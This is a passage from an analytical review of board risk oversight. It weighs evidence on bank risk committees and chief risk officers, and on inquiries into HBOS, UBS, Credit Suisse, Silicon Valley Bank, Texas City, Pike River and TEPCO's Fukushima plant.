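The chairs seemed to do more than approve whatever managers sent them. All 18 who answered a question about their main contact at the company named the chief risk officer, and most dealt with that officer both in person and by phone. In every bank transcript that covered the point, the chair or committee spoke with the officer outside meetings and without the chief executive. Several boards had created their committee only because of the Dodd-Frank Act, but no chair wanted to hand the work back to the audit committee.

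Open disagreement was still rare. Chairs rated how often their committee disagreed with managers about risk policy at an average of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. The chief risk officer may settle most differences with the chair before the meeting, or the committees may seldom have challenged anything important. Interviews cannot show which explanation is right, because chairs may flatter their own committees, and those running weak ones may have been less willing to talk. Stulz and colleagues also disclose that one of them chairs a bank's board, another consults for financial institutions and a third has been an expert witness in banking cases.

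### How much power the risk officer has

By 2008 every large American bank had someone who could be described as a chief risk officer, but some of these officers had far more power than others. Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), tried to measure the difference at 72 listed banks that held 78% of the assets of the American banking system. They built a risk management index from six facts about each bank:

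- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the bank's five highest-paid executives
- how the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the committee overseeing risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks

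Four of the six features concern the risk officer and two concern the board. Ellul and Yerramilli combined them using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation among banks as possible. If banks that pay their risk officer well also tend to make that person an executive, both features get large weights. This avoids choosing the weights by hand, but the weights reflect which features occur together, so a feature that prevents disasters could get a small weight if it is unrelated to the others.

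The pay measure also required some guesswork, because companies had to publish the pay of only their five highest-paid executives. If the risk officer was not among them, the researchers assumed he or she earned slightly less than the fifth. If a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay where they could. They argue that these choices would make a link between the index and lower risk harder to find.

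Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher returns during the crisis. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the gap between an average bank and one in the top sixth, was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the same rise was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method.

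Those percentages are relative to the average bank's 4.7% fall in share price on its worst days, so the absolute differences are small. A 13.2% reduction brings the fall to about 4.1%, and a 5.4% reduction brings it to about 4.4%. This could be a worthwhile improvement, but it is far from proof that a strong risk officer prevents a collapse.

The index may partly measure a bank's general caution, since a cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, without the officer causing the caution. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any culture that never changes, and a higher index was still linked to lower tail risk. They also looked only at the part of each bank's index that they could predict from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. That part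 was also linked to lower tail risk. This test assumes that what similar banks did in those years affected a bank's later risk only through that bank's own risk management, which is hard to check.

Another of their results suggests that culture matters a good deal. Russia's financial crisis in 1998 caused heavy losses at some American banks. Ellul and Yerramilli found no sign that the worst-hit banks learned from this by strengthening their risk management more than others did, and these banks still had weaker risk management in the following decade. Their directors almost certainly noticed the losses, but may have regarded them as bad luck or as an acceptable consequence of how the bank made money.

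It is also unclear whether the risk officer or the board accounts for the lower risk. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with better board oversight, measured by the risk committee's experience and how often it met. Over the longer period, it was associated with the officer's relative pay. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither factor on its own was clearly linked to tail risk.

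### Who the risk officer reports to

A chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive may have to warn about a strategy the chief executive is promoting. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested whether reporting directly to the board made a difference. They followed banks' share prices from July 2007 to December 2008 and adjusted for size, capital and other features of each bank. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than banks with neither arrangement, while banks whose officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse.

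These differences are huge, but they come from very few banks. Of the 85 banks with detailed information, seven had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. One or two unusual banks could account for much of the gap. The result supports having the officer report directly to the board, but it doesn't show how much this helps. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the officer to report to both the board and the chief executive.

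Aebi and colleagues also had data on 372 banks, including many small ones. In that larger group, neither having a risk committee nor having the chief risk officer on the executive board made a clear difference to share returns. Among the 85 banks with more detailed data, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with returns about five points higher. By these estimates, returns were about 12 points lower with a committee that met four times a year than with no committee, and about eight points higher with one that met eight times.

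Fewer than a quarter of the 85 banks had a committee, which is too few to establish seven meetings a year as an exact threshold. Still, a committee that meets rarely could plausibly do harm, because other directors may assume that it is watching the bank's risks and stop asking about them.

A risk officer could provide false comfort in the same way. A draft by Balasubramanyan and colleagues describes two relevant studies. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks took on more risk after hiring a chief risk officer, judging by their use of derivatives between 1995 and 2010. They attributed this to moral licensing, the tendency to feel freer to take liberties after doing something responsible. Hines and Peters concluded that the risk committees financial companies formed voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 had a largely symbolic effect.

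### Expert directors and hard-working boards

American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, according to Aebi and colleagues' summary of work by Bernadette Minton and colleagues. These banks' shares did better before the crisis and worse during it. Aebi and colleagues found some support for this in their own sample, where banks with more directors from banking or insurance tended to have lower returns in the crisis. These results are not what we would expect if boards neglected risk because they didn't understand it.

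The experts may have understood the risks and accepted them because they were profitable, in which case more training would have changed little. Or they may have gained their experience while markets were rising, and been as wrong about house prices as everyone else. Both explanations fit the high returns before the crisis and the low returns during it.

The finding that banks with expert voluntary risk committees had fewer bad loans does not necessarily contradict this. That study covered experts on committees that monitor risk, while Minton and colleagues counted experts across the whole board. A former banker may ask different questions when approving a growth plan than when checking whether the bank has stayed within its limits. Boards may also treat expertise as a substitute for a strong risk function. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more independent directors from finance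 scored lower on their risk management index.

How directors behave on the board may matter more than their backgrounds. Terry McNulty and colleagues studied how directors of British companies worked together around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. They found that companies had less financial risk where non-executive directors put in more effort and board members disagreed openly about decisions. This fits the evidence from hidden-profile experiments that groups miss facts when members quickly settle on a shared preference. But directors may find it easier to argue when a company is financially comfortable, so the disagreement did not necessarily make the companies safer.

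A written limit gives directors something specific to disagree about. Gontarek (2017), in *Risk Governance*, compared American banks with and without a board-approved risk appetite statement. The requirement to have a risk committee made little difference, but banks with a statement performed better and had lower loan losses. This may be because well-run banks were quicker to write one. ASIC's findings in Australia also show that a board can approve a limit and then tolerate a breach for months.

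### What a committee costs the rest of the board

Each new committee takes directors' time away from their other work and can leave the rest of the board less informed. Stulz and colleagues point out that listed companies typically have only three or four committees. Microsoft's board has no committee for its cloud business, even though that business is very valuable. The full board remains responsible for the work it delegates, so it must either repeat the committee's discussion, which saves no time, or rely on a summary that may leave most directors knowing little about the risk.

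In the most comprehensive study of how boards organise themselves, Renée Adams and colleagues (2021) found that giving formal authority to committees can impair communication and decision-making on the board. Committee members may form a clique, vote as a bloc or keep information to themselves. Oversight could suffer most when a danger involves both safety and strategy, because the people who understand the danger and the people who understand the strategy would be in different meetings.

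Intense monitoring may also have drawbacks. Olubunmi Faleye and colleagues found in 2011 that companies with more independent directors on their boards' monitoring committees made worse acquisitions and innovated less. Managers may share less with directors they see mainly as inspectors. But if a new product could seriously harm people outside the company, a board that slows it down may be doing something useful, even if researchers measuring company performance would count the delay as a failure.

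### Why the studies disagree

Banks that voluntarily created a risk committee probably had a use for one. By 2010, many of the banks still without one had boards that considered their business simple enough to manage without it. The Dodd-Frank mandate therefore required committees at banks that were less likely to benefit from them. Its disappointing result is weak evidence of what would have happened if banks with useful committees had abolished them.

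The studies cover only dozens of large banks, and very few of those banks fail. If a committee halved the yearly chance of failure from 2% to 1%, the expected number of failures among 50 banks over five years would fall from 5 to 2.5. Two groups of 50 banks could easily differ by that much by chance, even if committees had no effect. A finding of "no significant effect" therefore cannot rule out a valuable reduction in catastrophes.

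Because there are few failures to study, researchers use daily share prices instead, but this changes what they are measuring. The worst 5% of trading days come to about 12 or 13 days a year. A 4.7% fall on such a day is bad for shareholders, but it is not a rare catastrophe.

The studies measured risk officers differently. Ellul and Yerramilli accepted a chief credit officer or chief compliance officer as a risk officer if the job covered the whole bank, and then measured how important that person was. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the title and asked only whether the officer existed. Both sets of findings could be right, because a powerful officer may reduce losses while a weak one achieves nothing. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could also tell from public documents whether a risk committee was separate, had an independent chair and met every quarter, but not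 whether all its members understood risk management, which may have mattered more.

Banks can talk more about risk without changing what they do. The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in their annual reports for 2005 and 322 times in those for 2015. According to *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a research summary from the business school Drexel LeBow, the increase was unrelated to the requirements for risk committees and risk officers.

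Most of these measures track losses to shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested, so they miss harm to other people. Suppose two banks each have shares worth $20 billion, and one loses $20 billion while the other loses $60 billion. Shareholders lose everything in both cases, but at the second bank other people must bear the remaining $40 billion. A committee that reduced the larger loss to the smaller one would spare them that $40 billion, but share returns would be the same.

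The committees may not have been trying to protect the public from bank losses. The lawyer David Wishnick, in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026), argues that rational bank shareholders want more risk than is best for society, because the public bears part of the cost when the largest bets go wrong. Congress gave the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, power over how the new committees worked. Wishnick found that the Federal Reserve had not used it to give them an explicit duty to protect the bank's soundness and the financial system, tie members' pay to that goal, or hold members responsible for knowingly or recklessly failing to enforce risk limits. The Dodd-Frank mandate is therefore evidence only about committees that still answered mainly to shareholders, not about committees with a duty to the public.

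## Inquiries into banks that failed or lost heavily

After a bank collapses or loses billions, investigators can demand its papers and question the people involved. These inquiries can show what a director read on a particular day, which share prices and loan losses cannot. HBOS, UBS, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank have all gone through one.

### HBOS and its funding gap

HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001 when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged, turned to the Bank of England for emergency cash on 1 October 2008. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, traced the collapse to two dangers that had grown at the same time. HBOS lent much more than its customers deposited and borrowed the difference from banks and investors, who could refuse to renew their loans. It also lent heavily against commercial property, which tends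 to lose value in a recession.

The funding gap was easy to measure. HBOS's loans were 143% of customer deposits at the time of the merger and 170% at the end of 2007, well above the ratio at the other big British banks. The board's minutes for March 2005 already recorded that "HBOS was structurally illiquid", and every annual funding plan after that noted the growing reliance on borrowed money. Market borrowing still rose from £187 billion at the end of 2004 to £282 billion three years later.

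The directors saw the gap between loans and deposits mainly as a limit on growth. Phil Hodkinson, finance director from 2005 to 2007, later told a parliamentary commission that the frequent references to funding concerned the bank's ability to support growth in five to ten years' time, and that nobody was worried about its short-term liquidity. To ease that limit, the board sought more deposits and borrowed for longer, which raised the share of funding with more than a year to run from 33.5% in 2003 to 47.5% in 2006. But loans grew by 10% a year and deposits by only 5%, so the gap kept widening.

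The HBOS board met monthly, usually for two to three hours, with nine to sixteen items on the agenda. That allows between seven and a half and 20 minutes per item. Its meetings added up to 24 to 36 hours a year, about the same as those of the failed American community banks' boards, although HBOS had assets of £667 billion. Risk was not a standing item, but the audit committee's chair spoke at every meeting.

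Directors received a performance report of about 100 pages each month, in a pack that could run to many hundreds. They told the investigators they had enough time to read it. The investor relations team, whose job was to present the bank to shareholders, coordinated the performance report, and good news got more space than bad. Important messages were highlighted in red, but often so much was highlighted that the colour no longer helped.

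The figures on property were poor as well. In May 2006 a credit risk committee asked how much the whole group had lent against property, and several businesses could not say. A second set of figures in July still had many gaps. The committee sent it to Hodkinson and Andy Hornby, the incoming chief executive, for use in annual planning, and dropped its plan to take the matter to the full executive committee.

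Every month the directors received a list of approved loans above £75 million, and the list kept getting longer. The chairman, Lord Stevenson, said in one interview that he and others had questioned these loans, and in another that the board received the list "just to let us know". In January 2008 the head of corporate lending told the board that the bank's commercial property lending had grown very modestly compared with other banks'. His division's total loans had grown by 22% in the previous year, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone challenged him.

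One reason may be that directors often reached agreement privately before the meeting, and items without a consensus came off the agenda. A director with doubts might therefore never learn that a colleague shared them, much as members of the hidden-profile groups kept their separate facts to themselves.

John Mack, a former treasurer of Bank of America, joined the HBOS board in May 2007. He was the only non-executive director in the period who had worked in banking operations, and he told Stevenson and Hornby that the bank's liquidity worried him. His colleagues had been reading about the funding gap for years, which suggests they lacked banking knowledge more than time to read. Markets froze that summer. From 2008 to 2011, HBOS recorded £52.6 billion of losses on loans and securities.

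### The holding that UBS's risk reports left out

The Swiss bank UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. The bank investigated itself first and published a summary for shareholders in April 2008. Its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, then confirmed the main findings in *Subprime Crisis* (2008).

UBS's largest loss came from a $50 billion holding of "super senior" securities. Banks made these by pooling debts, in this case largely American mortgages to borrowers with weak credit, and selling claims on the pool in layers. The super senior layer loses money only after the layers below it are used up, so rating agencies gave it their top grade, AAA. It paid little interest, which made it hard to sell, and UBS's traders kept it.

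The size of the holding would have been the simplest warning sign, but senior managers never received a clear total. Their reports left out positions that the bank regarded as fully hedged, even though some of the hedges covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of a position's value. On a $50 billion holding, such a hedge would pay at most $2 billion, and UBS eventually wrote off $21.7 billion on these securities. The bank's top managers did not understand the extent of its exposure until August 2007.

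At UBS, a warning did reach the group's risk subcommittee. The bank had set up an in-house hedge fund, Dillon Read Capital Management, in June 2006. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on the news site Risk.net, people inside the bank were raising concerns about the fund's performance within six months. When the subcommittee discussed the fund's losses, internal auditors pointed out that AAA securities of this kind could lose their protection suddenly. The subcommittee was right to ask for a review, known as the "Deep Dive", of whether the investment bank had similar positions, but the answer came only after the crisis had begun.

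Meanwhile, senior managers spent much of their time closing the fund and moving its positions back into the investment bank. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that the fund "diverted the attention of senior management" from other key issues. This is the most direct evidence of crowding out in the four cases, although the fund's losses also prompted the Deep Dive.

In March 2007 the same subcommittee rejected, for the time being, a firm limit on balance sheet growth, which senior managers had discussed since 2005. Such a limit might have restrained the holding without anyone having to understand it. Yet UBS repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits and for loans to heavily indebted companies, where the danger was easier to see. That makes it more likely that the bank would also have restricted the super senior securities if its reports had shown them properly.

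### Credit Suisse and a client over its limits

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion after Archegos, trader Bill Hwang's private investment firm, defaulted in March 2021. The law firm that the bank's board hired to investigate conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents for Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

Archegos bet on shares through swaps, contracts in which the bank pays the client any gains on a share and the client pays the bank any losses. The bank holds collateral, called margin, in case the client cannot pay. In 2019 Archegos said another bank required less margin, and Credit Suisse cut its standard margin on new swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The margin was a fixed dollar amount, so it covered a smaller percentage of a position as the shares rose. If the shares in a $100 million position doubled in price, the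 original $7.5 million of margin would cover only 3.75% of the position.

Credit Suisse had the right to demand more margin when Archegos's holdings in a share passed an agreed size. The holdings regularly passed that size, but the bank never used the right. Before the margin cut, Archegos's swaps had never exceeded the bank's limit on potential losses. Afterwards, they exceeded it persistently and by large amounts.

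A management committee that oversaw risky trading clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again in March 2021. The bank did not reduce its exposure after either discussion, and nobody took the matter higher. Bloomberg reported that the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the days before the default. According to Hetzner (2021) in *Fortune*, top managers were unaware of the exposure until the collapse.

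Credit Suisse's risk systems had worked, and its investigators wrote that the risks from its client Archegos "were identified and were conspicuous". Staff close to the client knew about the risks but tolerated them, partly for fear of losing its business. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse’s Archegos disaster* adds that the unit's two co-heads each believed the other was running it. People at the top therefore did not know about risks that staff near the trading desk had accepted.

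### How Silicon Valley Bank got back within its limit

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American technology start-ups, put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. Rates rose in 2022 and the bonds lost value, while many start-ups were drawing on their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. The American deposit insurer initially estimated that the failure would cost it about $20 billion.

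The bank's estimate of how much value it would lose if interest rates rose had been over the bank's limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers began assuming that depositors would keep their money in the bank for longer, which lowered the measured risk although the bank's bonds hadn't changed. For example, if a bank holds six-year bonds and expects deposits to stay for two years, the mismatch is four years. If it then assumes that deposits will stay for five years, the mismatch shrinks to one year on paper.

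Managers did not properly highlight the bank's shortage of ready cash in their updates to the board until November 2022, four months before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve (2023), which supervised the bank, concluded that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage their risks. It also found that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as the bank grew.

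### Where each warning stopped

A board can fail to control a risk because nobody reports it, because it is hard to notice in the report, or because directors discuss it and decide to accept it. The cases do not fit neatly into these categories, partly because people at different levels of the same bank knew different things.

| Danger | How far it got | Explanation that fits best | Would more board time have helped? |
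|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS, funding gap | The board, from 2005 | Discussed and accepted, but misunderstood | Only with more banking knowledge |
| HBOS, property lending | The board, in scattered papers | Partly buried, partly accepted | Probably |
| UBS, super senior securities | A risk subcommittee, without the total | Never clearly reported | Little, unless directors asked what the reports left out |
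| Credit Suisse, Archegos | A management committee, twice | Accepted by managers and not escalated | Very little |
| Silicon Valley Bank, interest rates and cash | The board, late and in softened form | Buried, and perhaps accepted | Possibly |

The funding gap at HBOS is the hardest to classify. Directors knew about the gap, discussed it and took measures, which looks like acceptance. But they accepted it as a constraint on growth and apparently did not see that it also threatened the bank's survival. In Ocasio's terms, they noticed the issue and misinterpreted it. With more time to discuss it, they might have looked for new ways to borrow.

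Property is also a borderline case. The FCA and PRA thought the board was fully aware that the corporate division favoured property and weaker borrowers. But the board lacked a reliable total for the whole group, and the division's head kept describing the loans as good quality.

### Firms that came through 2007 in better shape

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) comes closest to providing a control group. Supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States examined eleven of the largest banks and securities firms in the autumn of 2007. Most of the losses came from securities based on subprime mortgages, and some firms had kept far more super senior securities than they realized.

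Firms that avoided the worst losses looked at risk across the whole company and shared information between departments. Their managers made their own estimates of what complex securities were worth. They compared several measures of the same risk, changed the assumptions behind them as markets moved, and used imagined scenarios more in stress tests. UBS, by contrast, based its stress tests on historical statistics and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic.

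The better firms also controlled total borrowing and cash more tightly, and often brought the treasury, which raises a bank's money, closer to risk management. At HBOS, the head of treasury services at one point reported to the head of a business that used the funding.

These practices affect what directors find in their board papers and how quickly a worry in one department can reach another, and none of them depends on longer board meetings.

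The comparison is useful but weak. The supervisors relied mainly on conversations with the firms, and they already knew which firms had lost money when they judged how well each was run. They also finished while the crisis was still under way. Lehman Brothers failed six months later, and by then a firm that had looked prudent at the end of 2007 could have been in trouble.

### The Walker Review on challenge and time

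In February 2009 the British prime minister asked David Walker, a senior adviser to the investment bank Morgan Stanley, to examine how banks' boards had performed. His remit later grew to cover other financial companies (Walker, *A Review of Corporate Governance in UK Banks*, 2009). That July he said that many boards had not properly understood the type and scale of their risks (quoted in StrategicRISK, *A UK government review of corporate governance encourages non execs and shareholders*). In November he called for a "more challenging environment" in the boardroom and said non-executive directors needed enough time to assess risk and ask tough questions (Macknight, *Walker Review Recommends Bank Board Overhaul to Monitor Bonuses*, 2010).

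Walker wanted several of the non-executives at a large bank to commit 30 to 36 days a year (City A.M., *WALKER REVIEW*) and all of them to receive training. He expected the chair to spend about two-thirds of their working time on the bank, according to the pay consultancy Guerdon Associates (2009). At eight hours a day, 36 days is 288 hours, at least eight times as long as the HBOS board met in a year. Directors would therefore spend most of the extra time on committees, reading, training and talking to staff.

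HBOS shows why Walker paired time with challenge and training. Its directors felt they had enough time to read the papers, but one executive, Jo Dawson, thought discussion suffered because the chairman gave his own view of a proposal before inviting questions. Other directors remembered a lively board, and one called it by far the best he had sat on. The minutes are too brief to show which account is right. At UBS and Credit Suisse, 36 days of diligent work might have made no difference unless directors had spent some of that time asking managers below the top level what the official reports left out.

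### Pay, competition, rescue and faulty models

Pay incentives could explain much of this even if attention was not scarce. UBS told its shareholders that its pay system gave staff "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", according to Lanka Business Online. Staff in HBOS's corporate division had incentives to raise revenue and little reason to think about risk. After the Archegos loss of $5.5 billion, Credit Suisse recovered about $70 million of pay, just over 1% of the loss.

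The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bigger bonuses. The managers thought super senior securities were safe, so they added more in the second quarter of 2007 and considered asking for higher limits. Bonuses may still have reduced their attention to the risks by giving them little reason to check whether the securities were safe.

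Competition explains the early stages of these cases well, but the later stages less well. Early on, UBS wanted to catch up with rival investment banks, HBOS wanted 15% to 20% of each of its main markets, and Credit Suisse cut its margin to match another bank. In the third quarter of 2006, some of UBS's competitors began reducing their exposure to American housing, so UBS was under less pressure to keep up, but it went on buying. When rivals withdrew from parts of property lending in September 2007, HBOS's corporate division planned to take advantage of their absence.

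Banks may also take more risk if they expect the state to save them. The inquiries contain little sign that directors thought this way. HBOS held itself to a stricter standard for ready cash than its regulator did, which a board counting on a rescue would have had little reason to do. The expectations of those who lent to banks may have mattered more. The FCA and PRA note that, until Lehman collapsed, markets believed some institutions were too big to fail. That belief would have made borrowing cheaper for large banks, and directors could have benefited from it without discussing it.

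Faulty models are the strongest rival explanation at UBS, where the main risk measures treated a top credit rating as meaning the same for a mortgage security as for a government bond. They also help explain Silicon Valley Bank, though its managers chose the new assumption when the old one put the bank over its limit. Faulty models explain very little at Credit Suisse, where people disregarded correct warnings.

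The slow response at UBS in 2007 and some of the confusion over property at HBOS are the events that limited attention explains best. Even there, ambition and bad data also contributed. None of the four inquiries describes a board that had a clear, accurate account of a threat to the bank's survival but ran out of time to discuss it.

### Hindsight and missing comparisons

Hindsight makes the relevant warnings much easier to find. HBOS's monthly performance reports alone came to about 4,500 pages between January 2005 and September 2008. Someone who knows that the bank ran out of cash will pick out every reference to funding. A director reading the 2005 reports also read about property prices, competitors, new regulations and record profits, and could not know which would matter most. Most stockbrokers' reports recommended buying HBOS shares throughout 2007.

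The FCA and PRA acknowledge that many of their judgements rest on hindsight, and they separately identify the decisions they consider poor even by the standards of the time. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission wrote that nearly all other market participants had made the same errors as UBS, and that supervisors had missed the danger too.

Most investigators also had a stake in the findings. The FCA and PRA had replaced the regulator that supervised HBOS, so their inquiry had to judge their predecessor's work. For that reason, Members of Parliament had brought in independent advisers for a similar inquiry in 2011, as Finextra's *MPs say FCA should lose enforcement powers after Hbos failures* explains, and they did so again for HBOS.

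The Federal Reserve reviewed itself and admitted serious failings, but the American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the Fed blamed a 2018 loosening of bank regulation instead of inflation and its own interest rate rises. Credit Suisse's inquiry reported to a committee of directors from the bank and its subsidiaries. American rules required the board or chief executive of the units that traded with Archegos to review risk reports every quarter. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, another Risk.net article, points out that the investigators did not discuss this duty.

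As with the minutes of the failed American banks, there is no comparable record for banks that behaved similarly but survived. Other large British banks also grew quickly, and some lent heavily against commercial property. If their directors had equally crowded agendas and confusing papers, those features cannot explain why HBOS failed and the other banks did not.

Archegos offers a partial comparison, because several banks dealt with the same client in the same week. Goldman Sachs avoided losses by acting promptly, according to *Credit Suisse and the Archegos collapse*, an article by the accounting firm BDO. This suggests that a bank could manage the danger, but the banks could not all have escaped by being quick, because early sales of a client's shares push down the price for banks that sell later. Firms other than Credit Suisse lost roughly $4.5 billion in total.

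## Inquiries into industrial and engineering disasters

Refinery and aircraft failures can kill people who never agreed to the risk, and such disasters often lead to public inquiries. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner used three of these inquiries to explain how organisations miss a growing danger.

### How disasters incubate

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) looked for common causes in the inquiries into three disasters. A coal tip slid onto a school and houses at Aberfan, Wales, in 1966; a train hit a heavy road transporter on a level crossing at Hixon, England, in 1968; and fire swept through the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man in 1973. He found rigid beliefs inside institutions, "decoy" problems that distracted people from the real one, and officials who disregarded complaints from outsiders.

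*Barry Turner*, a review of Turner's work, describes the stages of his model of disasters. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions that fit those beliefs. During the incubation period, events that contradict the beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. Then something triggers the disaster and shows that the beliefs were wrong. Afterwards, an inquiry helps people revise their beliefs and rules.

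At Aberfan, mining officials thought of danger as something underground, and the National Coal Board had no general policy for the tips on the surface. In 1963 a local council engineer wrote to the Coal Board's staff about the danger from slurry tipped behind the school. Three years later one of the tips slid and killed 144 people, 116 of them children.

Turner's theory is mainly about inattention, and it implies that more agenda time will do little unless someone questions the accepted belief. Like most of the bank inquiries, the theory rests only on cases that ended badly, so it matters whether anyone recognised the danger at the time and how far up the organisation their warning got.

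### Texas City and the injury rate

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled it. Flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, BP set up and paid for an outside panel led by former secretary of state James Baker. The panel examined safety oversight at all five of BP's American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

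The panel concluded that BP had wrongly taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, CBS News reported. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the pipes and vessels. Refineries' injury rates instead count personal injuries, such as falls and burns, per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. In 2004 the Texas City refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history, although three workers died in accidents there that year.

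A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of an explosion rises. A hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 injuries a year, or 1 for every 100 workers. A campaign about gloves and handrails cuts the injuries to 15, while worn equipment raises the yearly chance of an explosion from 1% to 5%. In most years there is no explosion, so the board sees a 25% improvement in safety even though the main danger has grown fivefold.

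The refinery's managers had a better warning two months before the explosion, when a consulting firm that had surveyed the workforce told them that workers had an exceptional fear of being killed in a catastrophe. BP's board monitored process safety using information from corporate managers, and the Baker panel found that the company's view of its refineries differed widely from their real condition. Those managers also had a financial target, since BP had asked its refineries to cut their budgets by 25% for 2005.

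The Chemical Safety Board wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety, and the Baker panel wanted an independent monitor to report to BP's board for five years. These remedies suit a board that has judged safety by injury rates, which don't measure the risk of a major accident, but that habit is hard to break. In April 2010, on the day BP's Macondo well blew out and killed 11 people, visiting managers were on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to praise its seven years without a lost-time injury.

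### Methane at Pike River

The Pike River coal mine in New Zealand exploded on 19 November 2010, killing 29 men. Methane occurs naturally in coal and is explosive when it makes up 5% to 15% of the air. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy wrote in its *Commission's Report* that the mine was new and that its owner had not finished the systems needed to produce coal safely.

Production was late and costs had risen. In July 2010 the board approved a bonus for workers to start hydro-mining, which cuts coal with high-pressure water. The bonus would shrink the longer they took. The chief executive left two months before the explosion. The board's health, safety and environment committee had not met for 13 months.

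Human Factors 101's *Pike River mine disaster* reports that four days before the explosion, the mine manager told the directors that methane was more of a daily nuisance than a significant problem. But the mine's records for the last 48 days contained 21 reports of methane at explosive levels and 27 of lower but potentially dangerous levels, an average of one a day. Each time the gas did not ignite was a near miss, and people in the experiments on near misses often felt safer after a lucky escape.

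The board's chairman, John Dow, testified that he had not known that methane frequently passed 5% or that workers had bypassed safety devices. Barrett reports in *'Horrified' Pike chairman admits failures* that Dow had expected managers to raise such problems at monthly meetings. The directors accepted a general assurance about gas instead of asking for specific figures, such as how many readings passed 5% in October.

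The Royal Commission found that the board was "distracted by the financial and production pressures that confronted the company". This is more direct evidence of crowding out than anything in the bank inquiries except the finding about UBS's in-house hedge fund. But attention may not have been enough. World Coal's *Pike River mine deaths could have been prevented* reports that the commission thought mining should have stopped until managers had the risks under control. A halt would have been very expensive for a company that badly needed to sell coal, so the directors had a financial reason not to press for an answer they might have to act on.

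### TEPCO's 15.7 metres

Managers at TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had a precise warning of a large tsunami. In 2002 a Japanese government panel said a large tsunami-causing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the north-east coast. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any one stretch. Modelling that TEPCO commissioned in early 2008 showed that such an earthquake could send a tsunami up to 15.7 metres above sea level at the plant. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level.

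Staff took the figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, in June 2008. A sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. On 31 July Muto decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the matter first, which would take several years, and TEPCO built no new defences in the meantime.

The estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami reached TEPCO's top executives only in a vague form. In February 2009 a manager told a meeting attended by the company's chairman and president that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. The chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, later told a court that he had left such matters to the nuclear division. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

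That February meeting was about the aftermath of a July 2007 earthquake, which had shut all seven reactors at TEPCO's largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and contributed to the company's first annual loss in 28 years. Executives were concentrating on repairs, restarting the reactors and resistance to shaking. In Turner's terms, the shaking may have been a decoy that distracted them from the danger of tsunamis. The safety review that would have covered tsunamis at Fukushima was originally due in 2009, but the Japanese parliament's inquiry found that TEPCO had postponed it until 2016.

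Muto's choice to commission a study can be made to look reasonable. Even if the government panel was right, a 6% chance over 30 years is about 0.2% a year, or about 0.6% over the three years of the study. A Tokyo court later put TEPCO's losses at 13.3 trillion yen, so the expected loss from waiting was about 80 billion yen, roughly what the wall would have cost. A wall begun in 2008 would still have been unfinished in March 2011, but watertight doors and better-protected rooms for electrical equipment would have taken less time.

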